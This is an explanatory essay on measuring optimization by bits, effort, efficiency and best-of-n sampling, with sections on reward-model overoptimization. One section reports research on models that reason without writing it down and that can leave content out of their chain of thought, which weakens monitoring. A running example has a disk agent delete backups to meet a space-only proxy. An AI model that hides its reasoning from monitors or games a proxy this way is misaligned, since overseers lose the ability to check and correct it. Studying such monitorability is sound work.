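Altair argues that a measure of optimization doesn't need utilities. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair distinguishes optimization, in which a system's state moves up an ordering, from agency. Only an agent has to choose between gambles, and so needs numbers for how much better one state is than another. Natural selection doesn't choose between gambles, since it produces random mutations and some of them die out. Altair reports never having needed to weight the ordering to understand optimization.

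One reply was that weights might make sense even without an agent. If a ball rolling down a hill ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, the frequencies could serve as something like utilities. The reply came with the caveat that this is somewhat circular, because we would define the ball's utilities by what it does and then measure how well it achieves them.

The research group Dovetail, in *Optimization*, also defines optimization by a state ordering and measures it in bits of surprisal. It lists expected utility as a further measure that is available only when we can attribute the optimization to a particular part of the system. (It uses "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.)

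Altair's position works well for scoring a result that has already happened, since no gamble remains, but less well for comparing policies, since averaging their bits reintroduces utilities.

The other objection is that difficulty and desirability are different. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* imagined someone who wants to maximize income and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, although the robbery may be much harder. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization. If a robber neither enjoys robbery nor makes much money from it, the difficulty isn't that impressive.

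Counting bits by rank doesn't fully capture difficulty either. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores far more bits.

A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines three people who each want to arrange ten heavy rocks in a wall of 100 cubbyholes, one in the bottom row, one in the left column and one in the top row. If all arrangements of identical rocks are equally likely by default, each goal is worth about 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth answered that energy matters because we could have used it elsewhere, so the description of the world should include what the lifting used up. The commenter wasn't persuaded, because a charged battery has few possible states and the waste heat it turns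 into has many. Someone who wants to keep the battery charged is therefore asking for a narrower set of states than someone who uses it to move a rock, even though moving the rock takes more energy.

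## Measuring effort, and where it disagrees with outcomes

Filling the top row of cubbyholes with rocks takes more lifting than filling the bottom row, although the two results are equally improbable. An effort measure captures that difference. For software, we could count several things as effort.

| Count | One unit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | One arithmetic operation by a processor | Whether the program wastes its operations |
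| Candidates tried | One possible solution that the agent tests | How much work each test takes |
| Search nodes | One position or partial plan that the agent examines | Knowledge that kept the search short |
| Reasoning tokens | One fragment of text written before acting | Thinking that the model doesn't write down |
| Tool calls | One command or request | What the command sets off |
| Time or money | One second or one dollar | The speed and price of the hardware |

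It also matters whether the work happens in sequence. If a thousand computers each test a thousand candidates, they test a million in total, but each tests only a thousand in a row, so the job takes a thousandth of the time one computer would need. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that Yudkowsky's formula includes neither the total number of trials nor the number that must happen one after another.

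Effort is much easier to measure than bits. The company with the full disk can read the number of commands and the elapsed time from a log, without knowing what the agent wanted or how much space employees would have freed without the agent. It can also set a limit on either before the agent acts.

The drawback is that an effort count depends heavily on who is searching. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post described power as what you notice when other minds affect the world, however they search. Effort is closer to what computer scientists study when they count the steps an algorithm takes, which depend greatly on the choice of algorithm.

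### Equal bits, unequal work

A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* compares two problems. In the first, you are given numbers x and z and must find a y such that x + y = z. The second is the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT), in which you are given a formula that combines true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not", and must choose values that make the whole formula true.

Suppose y has 1,000 binary digits, and the formula has 1,000 variables and exactly one solution. A random guess has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of solving either problem, so finding either solution counts as 1,000 bits of optimization. But a computer can find y almost instantly by subtracting, while nobody knows a method that solves every such formula quickly. The commenter concluded that a definition isn't very useful if it makes a basic calculator program as powerful as a machine that can solve any SAT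 problem.

An easier problem can score more bits than a harder one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) imagined a program that has to output ten million binary digits with no two neighbours the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings would make a nice song when played as an MP3 file, so a song scores fewer bits. Yet composing a song is much harder than producing the alternating string, which takes a few lines of code.

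Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string seems easy only because the commenter had already thought of the program and hadn't noticed the effort that took. If you had to submit random strings to a black box that answers only yes or no, the alternating string would be the harder one to find.

That is true for a blind searcher, but most searchers get some feedback. Another commenter pointed out that the alternating string would be much easier to find than the song if the box graded each attempt. If it reported how many neighbouring digits differ, you could work along the string, flip every digit to the right of each gap between digits, and keep the change if the count went up. This would take about ten million attempts. With yes-or-no answers, the expected number of attempts is a number about three million digits long, even though the result counts as the same number of bits either way.

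Yudkowsky accepts that the formula ignores this kind of structure. One reader compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many peaks, where a random pick is equally likely to hit either target. Yudkowsky said the difference was a matter of "how much effort something takes", which the formula doesn't try to describe. How hard a landscape is to search depends on the searcher. Natural selection climbs a smooth slope in small steps, while a human engineer can use the slope's curvature to work out where to jump.

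### A solved game, two buttons and a failed search

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky drew an odd conclusion from the reader's argument that easy problems need little optimization. Programmers had recently written a program that provably plays perfect checkers from the normal starting position. By that argument, checkers no longer needed any optimization, because the program plays as predictably as water runs downhill. A commenter objected that a problem can still require optimization after someone has found its solution.

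A program that looks up every checkers move in a stored table scores the same number of bits as a human champion who thinks for hours, if both get the same result against the same opponent. The program's effort depends on whether we count the work of building the table. If building it took 10¹⁵ operations and playing a game from it takes 40,000, then counting only the playing gives 40,000 operations per game. If we also count the building and spread it over every game played, the average is a little over 10¹⁵ operations after one game and about 1.04 million after a billion games.

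The two buttons from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one for the best possible world and one for a taco, take equal effort to press. The commenter who proposed them added that the difficulty of an outcome also depends on the surroundings, since a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard in a desert.

A different baseline partly solves this problem. If we assume that, without the agent, someone would press one of the two buttons at random, then the best world had an even chance of happening anyway and counts as only one bit of optimization. The taco, as the worse of the two outcomes, counts as zero bits. The commenter had considered this kind of fix, and thought that finding the right default distribution was then "the entire problem".

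An agent can also spend a lot and achieve nothing. 3DM's *OpenAI强力新模型！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026), an article on a Chinese games site, describes a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and had to write a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems under these conditions. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

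If only a checked proof counts as success, the four models scored zero bits, however much effort they spent. This may be a little harsh, since a model can have the right idea but fail to turn it into a formal proof. A preference ordering that ranked partial progress above no progress would give such a model some credit.

| | Low extremity | High extremity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low effort** | Pressing the taco button | Subtracting numbers with 1,000 binary digits; playing perfect checkers from a finished table; deleting the backup folder |
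| **High effort** | Working on an open problem for 72 hours without finding a proof | Solving a hard formula with 1,000 variables; GPT-6 Astra's proofs |

### Does exhaustive search deserve full marks?

Exhaustive search tries every candidate and keeps the best. Yampolskiy (2011) finds it remarkable that the simplest algorithm to discover and understand also gives exact answers to the hardest computational problems. But it is so slow that people rarely consider it for difficult problems of any size.

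Commenters on Armstrong's post, including Tim Tyler, objected that the algorithm gets the highest score anyway. Tyler saw no point in defining "optimisation power" and then using it to award "a brain-dead algorithm full marks".

Armstrong replied that an AI will score zero if it spends a year on an exhaustive search and someone then smashes it for producing nothing. Tyler answered that somebody then has to specify the limits, because otherwise exhaustive search gets a different score after ten minutes than after ten years.

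For example, a program that tests a million candidates per second needs 11.6 days to get through a trillion. If it has a month, it finds the best one and scores 39.9 bits, assuming that the candidates are equally likely and strictly ranked. In ten minutes, it gets through only 0.06% of them. It would still score something if it could hand over the best candidate so far, so Armstrong's zero applies only when an unfinished search is worthless. (The next section works out how many bits a partial search earns.)

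Armstrong's solution was to score a whole system, consisting of the agent, its code, its hardware and the power available to it. The definition then fails only if we want to score an algorithm in the abstract. Tyler conceded that the objection about resources was largely ineffectual, but still objected that the name "optimisation power" suggests a general ability, while the score applies to only a single problem.

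Armstrong's reply seems right, but it means that a score must be reported with a description of the system. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test for AI agents, show why the model's name isn't enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, as reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That run used a standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep.

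### Bits per unit of resource

Yudkowsky leaves resources out of optimization power but includes them in intelligence. An early essay of his, also titled *Optimization*, recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input. Yudkowsky objected that these are costs. He proposed measuring optimization power as before and dividing it by the resources used:

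efficiency = optimization power ÷ resources used

Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence "is efficient optimization." By this standard, natural selection is stupid. It has produced butterflies, which human engineers can't yet build, but it took billions of years. Yudkowsky argues that human engineers would make far better products if they had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and preferred a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs. Yudkowsky conceded that division is "a very naive method" and gave an example in which one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky suspected that the second mind is better designed. It does twice the work and reaches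 a result about a trillion times less probable than the first mind's. A fair comparison therefore has to hold either the budget or the target fixed.

The Erdős benchmark shows how much a model's measured efficiency can depend on its budget. At $300 an attempt and a success rate of about 3%, a solved problem cost GPT-6 Astra about $10,000, according to 3DM. With the budget relaxed, the model solved three more. All its attempts at the five problems cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution.

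The ratio also requires a single unit for resources. If one agent uses twice as much memory as another but half as much processor time, comparing their total resource use requires deciding how much memory an hour of processing is worth. Market prices would provide an exchange rate, but Yudkowsky complains that this lets hedge funds determine the values, and that a smarter economy might value the same resources differently.

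An agent's own trade-offs don't settle how to compare different resources either. Steve Omohundro has argued that an agent should balance its resources so that shifting a little computing power from one task to another gains nothing. If we could assume that an agent does this, we could compare its resources by how much expected utility a little more of each would add. But if an agent treats one unit of memory as equal to two units of processing, we can't tell whether memory is really worth more or the agent just uses its processors badly.

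We also need to decide when to start counting effort, as with the checkers table. A trained model can run on little compute because its developer has already used a lot of compute to train it. Instead of dividing, Yudkowsky's essay suggests accounting for this earlier effort by asking how much prior optimization it took to build a system that gets the same result with no more resources.

Efficiency also depends on where we set the zero point for bits. An agent that picks at random among eight ranked states averages 1.09 bits and does almost no work. Unless we subtract those bits, it will score as more efficient than nearly any agent that thinks before it acts.

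A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* raised the more basic objection that it never makes sense to care how efficiently an agent pursues its ultimate goal. Something is a resource only if spending it on one goal leaves less for another, and an agent pursuing its ultimate goal has, by definition, nothing else to save resources for. Efficiency is useful for judging how an agent pursues intermediate goals, such as freeing disk space, because the time saved can go toward other goals.

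Yudkowsky came to doubt that intelligence could be a single number and thought that a partial ordering might have to suffice. In this ordering, an agent that gets better results from the same resources ranks higher, and some pairs of agents have no ranking. Some real systems are easy to rank this way. OpenAI reports that in simulations of a computer-use test, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra scored higher in less time, so we can rank it above Sol without deciding how many extra points would justify an extra minute.

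### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

The most visible sign of effort in a language model is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Its tokens are easy to count, but the count has become a less reliable measure of how much thinking the model has done.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, relies on agents' written reasoning to see what they are doing. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

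According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, AISI's researchers gave models maths problems to solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the same student about six minutes.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in a study at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that unwritten reasoning improves as the base model gets better at predicting text (that is, as its perplexity falls). Some changes to a model's architecture also improve it. Developers want lower perplexity anyway, so Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more intelligent.

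The amount of computation per token also depends on a model's architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a model that runs its data through the same layers several times before producing a token. If a looped model makes four passes per token and an otherwise identical model makes one, 1,000 tokens from the looped model take roughly as much computation as 4,000 from the other. Counting processor operations captures this difference, which a token count misses.

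But a model that answers after a short chain of thought may really have done less computation than a similar model that wrote ten pages first, just as the checkers program does less work per move than the champion. The token count then reflects the effort accurately, but it would be a mistake to infer that the problem was easy or that the model couldn't have worked out anything complicated.

Models also have some control over what they write in their reasoning. When AISI told models to leave certain content out, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. AISI's test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

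### Difficulty in human hours

METR measures a model's *time horizon* in human time rather than the model's own. It has human experts attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses the time they need to measure each task's difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If a model completes half of the tasks that take people five hours, its horizon is five hours, even if it finishes each one in ten minutes.

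At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon is now about one human working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, and that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20.

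The figure of a week applies to tasks where success is easy to check. METR also tried tasks that need more judgment, and the models did worse than people on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one where models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful.

Human time is a better measure than bits in some of the earlier cases. A person needs far longer to solve a hard SAT formula than to do a subtraction of the same size, so the formula counts as more difficult, and the two buttons count as equally easy. But a person without a calculator could spend days multiplying two very long numbers, which a computer can do in an instant, so human time can exaggerate how hard a problem is for a machine.

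Even within METR's own tasks, difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks barely get harder for AIs as human time rises from about two minutes to 30. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

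The human times are uncertain too. METR's original method averages the successful human attempts and ignores the failed ones. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a one-week (40-hour) horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the pace of improvement is much better established than the length of the horizon.

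## How many bits a given amount of search produces

For a simple kind of search called *best-of-n sampling*, an exact formula gives how extreme the outcome is for a given amount of effort. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, each independently of the others, and a program scores them and keeps the best one. The effort is n, and the baseline is the base model that writes the answers.

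Suppose the company with the full disk has its base model write 100 clean-up plans, and a program runs only the plan that should free the most space. How many bits does that plan score on average, compared with a single plan from the same model?

### From samples to bits

Assume for now that no two answers tie. Let v be the probability that a fresh answer from the base model is at least as good as a given answer. An answer with v = 0.01 is in the top 1% and scores 6.6 bits. For a random answer, v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

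We can build up the score one draw at a time. The first answer is a random pick, which averages 1.44 bits. After n draws, each answer is equally likely to be the best, so the nth draw has one chance in n of beating all the earlier ones. If it does, its v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and the previous best answer's v, which adds another 1.44 bits on average. The nth draw therefore adds 1.44/n bits, and the total is

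expected score = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) ÷ ln 2 bits

The sum in brackets is the nth harmonic number, H_n, and 1 ÷ ln 2 is 1.44.

| Answers drawn | Expected score (bits) | KL divergence from the base model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 200 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 14.1 | 11.8 |

Each further bit requires doubling n, because new records become rarer. From the 101st draw to the 200th, we expect about 0.69 new records, each adding about 1.44 bits, for a total of one bit. The next 100 draws add 0.58 bits.

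The unfinished exhaustive search from the previous section tests 600 million of its trillion candidates in ten minutes. If it tests them in an order unrelated to their quality, the best candidate found by then scores about 30 bits on average, three-quarters of what the complete search produces in 11.6 days.

These are averages, and single runs vary. The standard deviation is about 1.8 bits for any large number of answers. The best of 100 answers has a 9% chance of scoring at least ten bits, which is a typical score for the best of several hundred. So a single result is only a rough guide to how much search produced it.

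Ties lower the score. In the earlier example, the base model deletes the backup folder in 1% of runs. If no other plan frees as much space, deletion scores 6.6 bits, which is the maximum however many plans there are. The formula would give 10.8 bits for 1,000 plans. More plans do raise the chance that deletion is among them, from 10% for ten plans to 63% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000.

### How far selection moves behaviour

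Best-of-n sampling changes which answers we get without changing the model. We can measure this change with behavioural divergence, which depends on neither effort nor outcomes.

To calculate it, let u = 1 − v be the share of the base model's answers that are worse than a given answer. For that answer to win, it must come up in one of the n draws, and the other n − 1 draws must all be worse. This makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as in a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers. For a winner, ln u averages −1/n, so

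KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

A nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit and equals 1.44 bits. The right-hand column of the table converts the result to bits.

Researchers commonly treated this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami et al., 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. The formula is nearly exact if the base model is unlikely to give the same answer twice in n draws. But suppose the model can only answer "heads" or "tails", with equal probability, and heads is the better answer. Selection can at most double the probability of heads, so the divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula gives 11.8 bits for 10,000 draws. According to Beirami et al., *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a wider class of models, including ones with continuous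 outputs.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the best of n answers beats a single new answer from the base model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 99% for 100 answers and 99.99% for 10,000. Going from 100 to 10,000 answers adds 6.6 bits, but the difference is hard to notice in head-to-head comparisons with the base model.

Behavioural divergence limits how much outcomes can change. Suppose that any given action has the same probability of leading to each outcome, whichever policy chose it. The *data-processing inequality* then states that

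KL divergence between outcomes ≤ KL divergence between actions

This is because the outcomes carry no information about which policy is running beyond what the actions carry, so an observer who sees only the outcomes can't tell the policies apart better than one who sees the actions.

The reverse doesn't hold, because behaviour can change a lot without affecting outcomes. Suppose the base model gives its temporary folder one of 1,024 names at random, and a retrained version always uses the same name. If nothing else changes, the behavioural divergence is ten bits, but the company ends up with the same files and free space.

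The inequality compares whole distributions, so it doesn't contradict the table, where the expected score exceeds the divergence. A policy identical to the base model has zero divergence, but its random picks still score 1.44 bits on average.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that KL also limits the gain in average reward. If every reward lies between 0 and some maximum, the gain over the base model is at most that maximum times √(KL ÷ 2), with KL in nats. This bound is informative only below two nats, because above that it exceeds the largest possible gain. Best-of-n reaches two nats at about 19 answers.

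Two policies with the same divergence can also behave very differently. Suppose the base model takes some action once in a million runs. Best-of-100 sampling can raise that probability at most a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. But a different policy with the same 5.2 bits of divergence could take the action in about 30% of runs, provided that it otherwise stayed close to the base model. (A later section considers limits on KL divergence as a safety measure.)

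### When the score is only a proxy

So far, the program has ranked answers by exactly what the agent prefers. In practice, the score is often a proxy for what people want. The company wants both free space and its backups, but the program ranks plans only by how much space they free, so when it samples 100 plans, it deletes the backups 63% of the time. Sampling more plans still produces more bits, but only as measured by the proxy's ranking.

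With language models, the proxy is usually a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when answers are strongly selected for a high score on such a proxy. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They had this model choose between pairs of answers and trained smaller proxies, with three million to three billion parameters, on its choices. They then picked the best of n answers by a proxy's score and used the large model to score the answers they had picked.

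As n grew, the true reward (the large model's score) first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, it followed

true reward = d × (α − β × d)

α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to the base model's level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at three nats, or about 54 answers, the gain would be gone at 12 nats, or about 440,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies did better. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

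Even with a perfect score, reward would grow somewhat more slowly as the search widened. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if rewards follow a normal distribution, the average reward of the best of N answers grows like √(2 ln N) standard deviations. The best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. Going from 100 to 10,000 answers therefore nearly doubles the number of bits but increases the reward's distance above the mean by just over half.

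Noise in the proxy reduces the gain further, because selection partly favors answers that scored well by chance. But Gao and colleagues show that well-behaved noise, such as a normal distribution, can't make the true reward fall. They mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation, that a proxy can be accurate on typical answers from the base model but not on the ones that best-of-n selects.

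For problems with right and wrong answers, the turning point depends on the highest scores in each group. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed, right answers win at first when their average score is higher. Wrong answers win eventually if their scores are more spread out, even if their average is lower. The two maxima draw level at roughly

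n = exp( (difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 3,000 answers if the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, but at about seven if it is 1.5. Both figures use an approximation for large n, so the second is rough, but they show how sensitive the crossover is to a few unusually persuasive wrong answers.

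Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that as n grows, the average true reward of the chosen answer changes direction at most once. They state this for any bounded true reward, which seems too strong. Suppose the only good answers are those the proxy ranks between the top 10% and the top 1%, and those it ranks in the top 0.01%. Best-of-n then picks a good answer 9% of the time with one draw, 70% with 20, about 10% with 1,000 and almost always with 100,000, so the average reward changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

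That condition may often be roughly true. Khalaf and colleagues tested small proxies with 12,600 answers per prompt. In some runs the true reward peaked and then declined, and they could locate the best n. Their method needs true scores for a sample of answers. Another option is to pick randomly among the n answers, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. Aminian and colleagues found that this reduces the harm from a flawed proxy, especially when the proxy is poor.

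The amount of training data also limits how much selection can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They assume that the rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. When the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising that number to roughly its fourth power. For best-of-n, the result also suggests increasing n roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, since the divergence grows with ln n.

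Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the humans and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest true reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%. That difference is too small to tell which is right, although the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. Growth in direct proportion to the number of comparisons explained only 57%.

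Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimizing a proxy becomes harmful. The results above don't refute this, because each way of finding the point needs extra information. Khalaf and colleagues need true scores. Yano and colleagues estimate the point without labels, but they have to assume that the group of answers with the higher average score is the correct one. These methods seem workable for maths problems with checkable answers, but much less so for a general-purpose agent whose true reward nobody can measure.

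### Where the conversion fails

The formula for bits assumes independent draws from a fixed base model. Most capable search programs don't meet this assumption and can produce far more bits from the same number of candidates.

A learned model can guide the search so that each candidate yields more bits. Suppose every candidate comes from the top 1% of what the base model would write. Each then starts with an extra 6.6 bits, and the best of 100 scores 14.1 bits, the same as the best of 10,000 unguided candidates. Someone who counts only the candidates would miss the effort that went into training the guiding model.

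Feedback between steps can reduce the search needed even further, as in the alternating-string example. Finding a number between one and a billion takes about 500 million guesses on average if you learn only whether each guess is right, but at most 30 if you learn whether it is too high or too low. With that feedback, each further bit takes one more guess instead of twice as many.

Text generators can use a similar shortcut by choosing among several continuations after each block of text, instead of waiting for complete answers. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples. The shortcut works only if a program can evaluate unfinished answers, for example by distinguishing a promising half-written proof from a hopeless one.

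The conversion also fails when training changes the base model. In best-of-n, doubling the samples adds about one bit of divergence. In reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to earn more reward, Gao and colleagues found that doubling the training steps roughly quadrupled the divergence when nothing penalized it. Best-of-n would need about 30 trillion samples to reach a divergence of 30 nats.

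That extra divergence doesn't necessarily bring more reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimated the maximum reward a policy could get at each level of KL divergence, on a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n, with up to 10,000 answers, came close to the maximum throughout, while two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, got only a fraction of the maximum. Gao and colleagues had already concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods, since a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward.

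Developers can also train a model to imitate the answers that best-of-n selects. Beirami and colleagues cite several such efforts, and note that the developers of Llama 2 used best-of-n answers to train it further. If a model imitated best-of-100 perfectly, a single draw from it would average 7.5 bits measured against the original model, and the best of 100 draws would average 14.1. Measured against the new model, a single draw would average only 1.4 bits, because it is a random pick from that model.

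## Choosing what to compare the outcome with

A score in bits depends on what we imagine in the agent's place. The table shows four options for the disk agent's two runs, using invented probabilities instead of the earlier log of ordinary hours.

| In place of the agent | Chance of freeing at least 40 GB | Bits | Chance of freeing at least 400 GB | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for an hour | 1 in 65,536 | 16 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 |
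| Random valid commands | 1 in 8 | 3 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| The previous version of the model | 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| A competent administrator | Certain | 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 |

The administrator often gets to 400 gigabytes by moving old backups to cheaper storage. The agent runs the same deletion command on the same disk in every row, but its score falls from 20 bits to 1.

The sorting can't score higher than the deletion on any baseline, because any hour that frees at least 400 gigabytes also frees at least 40, so the larger result can't be the more probable one. But the gap between the two runs varies with the baseline, from one bit to seven, and comparisons between agents with different tasks can reverse. Suppose a second agent compresses a database and scores eight bits against random commands and five against the previous model. The disk agent's deletion then scores two bits higher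 than the compression against random commands, but three bits lower against the previous model.

Each of the four baselines is reasonable for a different purpose. A customer deciding whether to pay for an upgrade wants the comparison with the previous model, while a company considering giving the administrator's job to the agent wants the one in the last row. Someone worried about side effects might prefer the first row, which is closest to the inaction baselines discussed in the next section.

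People's everyday judgments seem to use something like the last row. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that an obvious solution doesn't impress us, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. Yudkowsky gives this as one reason many people in 2008 said AI had made no progress. They compared programs with what any person could do without apparent effort, and the programs did worse.

Altair accepts in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) that there is often no objective way to choose the comparison. One example is a rocket programmed to carry samples from another planet back to Earth. We could treat every place in the region around both planets as equally likely for the samples to end up. Or we could take into account how much energy the fuel releases, or count only the orbits that pass through the launch site. The more we assume we know about the rocket, the more probable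 its arrival becomes, and the fewer bits of optimization we measure.

### Adding possible answers

If we simply count outcomes, the score depends on how many we include. Armstrong imagined an agent that has to print a whole number and prefers smaller ones, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, 0 is the best of 10¹⁰ possible numbers and scores 33 bits. With twenty digits, it scores 66 bits, although printing 0 is no harder.

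Tim Tyler had raised the same problem, using prime numbers as an example. The smallest prime above a million is the same whether we search up to a billion or up to a trillion, but finding it scores about ten bits more in the second case.

The scores stop making sense if the number of digits has no limit. Whichever number an agent prints, raising the limit makes its score grow without bound if the agent prefers small numbers and shrink toward zero if it prefers large ones, because nearly all the other numbers are then larger than the one it printed.

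An agent can even get a high score without doing anything. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics either hold or break in one of a huge number of ways. If we list 1,023 ways of breaking them and give all 1,024 outcomes equal weight, any agent that prefers the laws to hold scores ten bits by sitting still.

The commenter proposed using the probabilities of what would happen without the optimizer. This works well for the laws of physics, since outcomes that break them get practically no probability. It helps less with the printer, because someone still has to decide what the printer would do without the agent. If it would print random digits until the paper is full, a wider printer does make 0 less likely. If it would print nothing, we need to know how the agent ranks a blank page.

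### Matching worlds with and without the agent

Armstrong also found a problem with saying that eight states would be equally likely if the agent didn't exist. A full description of a state of the world includes whether the agent is in it. The eight states without the agent may be equally likely, but the agent didn't bring about any of them. Before we can say that it reached the second best of the eight, we have to match its world with one of the eight that is the same "apart from" the agent.

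This requires *coarse-graining*, treating detailed states as one outcome when they differ only in ways that don't matter. For example, the disk agent leaves behind a log of commands and a slightly higher electricity bill. If we treat all worlds with the same amount of free space as one outcome, we can ignore these traces and look up 400 gigabytes of free space in the baseline.

Yudkowsky's account already relies on preferences that ignore most details. In one of its examples, a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Under the laws of physics, forcing the switch into the right position must release a little waste heat, which adds as much disorder as the switch loses. The act still counts as optimization because we care about the switch, not the heat.

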